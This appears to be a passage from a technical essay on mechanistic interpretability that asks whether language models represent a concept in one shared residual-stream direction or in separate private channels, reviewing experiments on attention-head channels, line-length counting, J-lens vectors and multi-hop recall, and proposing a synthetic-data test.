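| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By time 1.5, each writer matches its own reader almost perfectly in every row. But without cross-use, training doesn't align the two pairs with each other, and they stay at right angles however long it lasts. Sharing a direction wouldn't be more efficient either. A pair needs a total squared length of at least 2 to pass on a signal of 1, so two pairs need at least 4 whether or not they share a direction. Sharing is harmful if reader 2 causes mistakes whenever it responds to writer 1. In that case, a is in effect negative, and the difference grows faster than the common part.

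The effect of a little mixing is harder to judge. With a = 0.1, the writers' directions largely agree by time 5, but each vector is then about 130 times its starting length. In a real network, the benefit of strengthening the signal further would have shrunk long before that. But once each pair works well, most of the remaining error comes from texts that need a crossed connection, and training on those texts would keep pulling the pairs toward a shared direction.

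The output embedding u can also make the pairs' directions more similar. If training rewards each writer with strength q for raising the word's score, a pair without cross-use ends up pointing along the sum of (q/p)u and its two starting vectors. With q = p, the cosine between two such pairs is 0.33 if the starting vectors have length 1, and 0.98 if they have length 0.1. The output embedding is effectively a reader shared by all the writers, so Nanda's exception should apply mainly to circuits that seldom lead the model to output the word.

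In this model, whether a concept keeps separate directions seems to depend less on how many circuits use it than on whether those circuits use each other's output. Replacing each pair with a group of N writers and M readers multiplies both growth rates by √(NM), so their ratio stays the same. A concept with a thousand users could therefore keep two directions if the users form two groups that never use each other's output.

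### Mapping a whole model's connections

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection between the components of seven models, using only their weights. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the writing vector of one and the reading vector of the other. For attention heads, the score combines many such cosines, and the directions along which the heads write and read most strongly count more. Wang then compared each score with the score that a random rotation of one component would give.

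In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs scored well above chance for connections through the second head's keys, and 34% scored well below. For connections through what the second head copies, the figures were 25% and 65%. A score below chance means the directions the second head reads are closer to right angles with the first head's output than random directions would be. During the training of two Pythia models, 61% to 84% of the connections through keys and queries rose above chance within the first thousand steps, and none fell below. Below-chance scores appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and increased until the end of training.

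We would expect this order if components first converge on common directions and later separate wherever they interfere with each other. But the scores compare whole matrices, so two heads with little overlap may be handling different concepts.

Single neurons have connections of their own. Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.2, while chance would produce about 14 among the 620 million possible pairs. A connection this strong isn't necessarily private, because two neurons also have a cosine of 0.2 if each has a cosine of 0.45 with the same widely used direction and they share nothing else.

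To test copying, Wang used the weights of all the heads together to pick out two directions, then deleted them from the residual stream. This removed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated sequences in six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, while deleting two random directions raised it by at most 0.2. Copying therefore depends on directions that much of the rest of the model also needs.

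### Channels between particular heads

Better candidates for private channels come from the "Mary and John" task, where the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a "mover" head copies a name to the output, and a few "inhibition" heads in earlier layers make it attend less to the repeated name. *Talking Heads* splits each inhibition head's output into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. In one of these heads, a single part connects to the mover head far more strongly than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. Removing the most strongly connected part of one inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%.

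The channel carries the position of the name to avoid, not the name itself, so no single word stands for its signal. Pushing the output of one inhibition head in one direction along the channel's line made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were.

Several inhibition heads write to the channel and the model also uses it for other tasks, so it isn't strictly private either. One such task is finding which item is missing when a list is repeated. A single line can't distinguish many items, but three parts from two of the inhibition heads span a three-dimensional space in which each position has its own region. At around ten items, the regions become small and fragmented. Moving the activations to the region for the right answer raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. A small group of heads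 thus shares its own format, and the format's limited size makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The same method didn't find a low-dimensional channel for a known connection in the induction circuit, where an earlier head writes which token came before.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced such signals one prompt at a time. Each time a head attended to a token, they split the output of every earlier component along the directions that the head uses for its queries and keys. They then removed these pieces, starting with the most influential, until the head no longer attended to the token. Most of the signals they found lay along a single direction.

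In GPT-2 small, the mover head received quite different signals depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name. When it was the second, four heads marked it with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the first, the labels referred to more general cues about sentence structure. The summed signals at the end of the sentence had a negative cosine between the two cases. Franco and colleagues interpret this as different mechanisms feeding the same head. The difference may also partly reflect the line in *Talking Heads* along which opposite signs stand for the first and second names.

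They also gave the task to the multilingual model mGPT in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits reused many of the same heads but not always the same signals. Circuits were most alike when their prompts gave the names in the same order, and next most alike when their prompts were in the same language. The more distantly related two languages were, the more their circuits differed, with a correlation of 0.88, though four languages give only six pairs to compare. So a component that serves every language can still read some of its input in a format specific to one language, since a head reads along many directions at once.

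### Counting characters in a line

Some texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, estimate the width, and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. For each character position in a line, from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream over tokens at that position. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

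Deleting this six-dimensional subspace in an early layer strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. Changing the position within the subspace changed where the model broke the line. Some attention heads detect that a line is nearly full by rotating the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width.

The model mainly needs the count for one purpose, and the curve is a specialised format for it. Many heads build the curve together, because no single head produces enough variation alone. The format therefore isn't limited to one component writing the count and one reading it.

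*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the count also exists in a shared form. Sonnet 4.5 read 11 short passages with fixed line widths. When it only had to continue a passage, numbers almost never appeared among the top J-lens tokens, and swapping the J-lens vectors for the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When it had to say how long a line was, numbers did appear, and in one example the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed the model's answer from "F" to "S" when it had to give the first letter of the count, even though that answer contains no number.

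The same happened with grammar. Before each passage, the model was asked for either the next word or a property of the text. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared among the top ten J-lens tokens. When asked for the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and words for adjectives appeared among those tokens at three positions in the passage. Another passage gave the same result for the past tense. The predicted word had the right property in every case, so the model was using the information under both questions.

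These experiments fit the two-pair model, with one form for the circuits that predict text and another for the circuits that answer questions about it. They also show that the separation isn't final, because the model can produce the shared form when a question requires it. They don't show that only a few circuits use the first form. The J-lens detects only directions linked to words, so it could miss a direction that many text-predicting circuits share.

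A broader test supports this. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for the words the model was about to say. This barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and judgments of grammaticality, but the heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Many circuits that classify or recall evidently use other directions.

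### The small part of a concept that matters

Most of Sonnet 4.5's representation of a concept lies outside the concept's J-lens vector. If "basketball" had exactly one direction and the J-lens found it exactly, the whole representation would lie along that vector. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6% to 7% of the squared length, so its cosine with the whole vector is about 0.25, an angle of 75 degrees.

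Yet that small part accounted for most of the vectors' effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped its choice for another item, scaling every change to the same size. Using the J-lens part of the concept vectors brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Using the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers held the relevant J-lens components at their original values. Plain J-lens vectors did so in 88%.

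The remainder could be a set of private copies of the concept, but there are at least two other possibilities. First, a request to talk about basketball also activates related facts and expectations about the answer, which belong in the average but aren't part of "basketball". Second, J-lens vectors are detecting directions, which can differ a lot from what the writers add to the stream, so the remainder could include part of the writers' vector.

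The J-lens selects its vectors for the task of saying the concept, so two-step questions, where the model has to use a concept without saying it, are a fairer test. On these questions, the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. Holding the J-lens components for the concept fixed reduced the remainder's success rate to 6%. The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the concept again in the shared form. That would make some of it an earlier stage of the same representation instead of a separate channel to the output.

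### The trait of the previous character

In cases of negative cross-use, a model can do better with two directions for one concept. For example, in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a circuit that uses Bob's trait would make mistakes if tallness had the same direction for Alice as for Bob.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, and trained a probe to recover the characters' traits from a middle layer. The probe had four sets of trait detectors and learned which set to use for each character at each position. One set specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. The weights of these two sets correlated at only 0.11. The relationships among traits also differed between the two sets, with a correlation of 0.34, so one set isn't just a rotated copy of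 the other.

Different circuits use the two forms. To answer "Who came after Alice?", attention heads find the position where the previous character is Alice, and replacing the information about the previous character changed the answer. MLP blocks also combine the two forms to detect that neighbouring characters have opposite traits. But changing the copy of a character's trait stored on the next character's tokens had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. For these questions, the model used only the copy on the character's own tokens, even though a probe could also read the trait from the next character's tokens.

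As with refusal, "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" can be considered two concepts, which seems right here because they call for different answers. But circuits that read one form can't use information that exists only in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest this is why many models misread sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which tie two people to the same word. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on such sentences, while most models did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded in both cases. However, the probe's weights describe how to detect a trait, and such weights can differ more than the vectors that circuits write.

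### Facts that arrive too late

A shared direction is useful only to components that come after the one writing to it. In the two-pair model, a reader in layer 5 can't use what a writer in layer 20 produces in the same pass, so this combination doesn't push them toward a shared direction.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied what happens when a model needs two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They inserted activations from such prompts into another prompt that makes the model describe what they represent. In six open models, Lennon typically became readable in the early layers at "Imagine", and Ono in later layers at the end of the prompt.

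The models often failed even when they could recall each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the models retrieved the first fact too late, after the layers that store the second. They copied the activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and ran the model from there. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers gave the right answer. This also suggests that early components can read some of what late layers write, so the format can't change completely with depth.

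The figure is an upper limit, because the researchers counted a case as a success if any combination of layers worked. The timing evidence is also mixed. In four of the six models, the first fact appeared later in failures than in successes, by 0.2 to 3 layers on average, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

More recent models can carry out several steps late in a pass. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the model, then 42 about 8% later, and 49 only in the last few layers. So the circuits that multiply and add could still read intermediate results at that depth. Looking up stored facts that late may be harder, because a model would need a second copy of each fact in its later layers.

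A model avoids the problem when it writes down an intermediate result, because the result then enters the next pass at the first layer. In the test that removed the strongest J-lens vectors, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school maths problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

### Few users, automatic use or no single word

Few of the cases so far isolate narrow use as the cause, although they are often taken together as evidence that narrowly used concepts keep their own directions. A concept may also stay out of the J-space because the model uses it automatically, or because the vocabulary has no single token for it.

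| Case | Few users? | Automatic use? | No single-token name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to avoid a repeated name | Yes, a few heads | Probably | Yes |
| Character count while wrapping lines | Many writers, one main purpose | Yes | No |
| Part of speech of the next word | Unknown, probably many | Yes | No |
| Language of a passage being continued | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Trait of the previous character | Unknown | No | No |
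| "Twenty-two" when each digit is a token | Probably not | Sometimes | Yes |

The passages in Spanish are the clearest evidence against relying on the number of circuits that use a concept. Swapping the language changed the model's answers about it but not the language the model wrote in, even though nearly every circuit that produces Spanish text depends on the language. "Spanish" was about as common among the top J-lens tokens when the model continued a passage as when it answered questions, so the shared direction was active, but the circuits that continued the text didn't depend on it.

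"Automatic use" covers more of the cases, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a computation as automatic because it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, calling a computation automatic can't explain why it doesn't depend on the J-space. The two-pair model offers a possible cause. A language model continues text constantly, so training can give that task dedicated connections, and questions about the text's language or grammar may be too rare to make the two groups of circuits share a direction. Features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping, which fits this account.

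The J-lens has no vector for a concept that no single token names, however many circuits share that concept's direction. Gurnee and colleagues think some autoencoder features may be closer than J-lens vectors to the model's real shared directions, because the features don't have to correspond to single tokens.

Extensions of the J-lens that capture words and phrases of several tokens can help tell the explanations apart. Suppose such a lens gives "twenty-two" its own vector. If swapping that vector for the one for "thirty-five" changes the answers to many different questions, the concept already had a shared direction, and the original lens missed it only because the concept has no single token. If the swap works for some circuits but not for others that use the same number, the missing token can't be the whole explanation.

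### Varying only who uses whose output

Researchers can't tell from an existing model how much the number of circuits using a concept matters, because concepts used by many circuits also tend to appear often in text and to have names. They could instead train small models on synthetic text that controls each of these factors separately.

For example, the text could describe many clubs, each with its own flag and mascot. It would imply a club by naming either a member or a town where the club meets. For half the clubs, passages about members would mention only the flag, and passages about towns only the mascot. For the other half, all four combinations would be equally common. Every club would have the same number of members and towns, and its name would appear equally often. Some members and towns should appear only in passages that link them to a club, so that the model has to identify the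 club before it can answer questions about them.

At several checkpoints, researchers would add up the vectors the model writes for a club, with one sum for passages about members and another for passages about towns, and measure the cosine between the two sums. If the two-pair model is right, the cosine should be much higher for clubs with mixed passages. Researchers could also ask for the mascot in a passage about a member of a club whose passages had never mixed. The model should answer correctly at once if it has a shared direction for the club, and fail if it has two private ones.

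The experimenters would then increase the kinds of clue and question from two each to ten each, keeping the total amount of text and the share of mixed combinations fixed so that only the number of users changes. The two-pair model predicts that more users would speed up agreement within each group, but wouldn't bring groups together if they never mix. It doesn't predict exactly how much mixing is enough to do so, and the 40% threshold from Saxe and colleagues' simulations may not carry over to models with a vocabulary. Repeating the experiment with clubs that have one-token names, longer names or no names would show how far the output embedding can replace that mixing.
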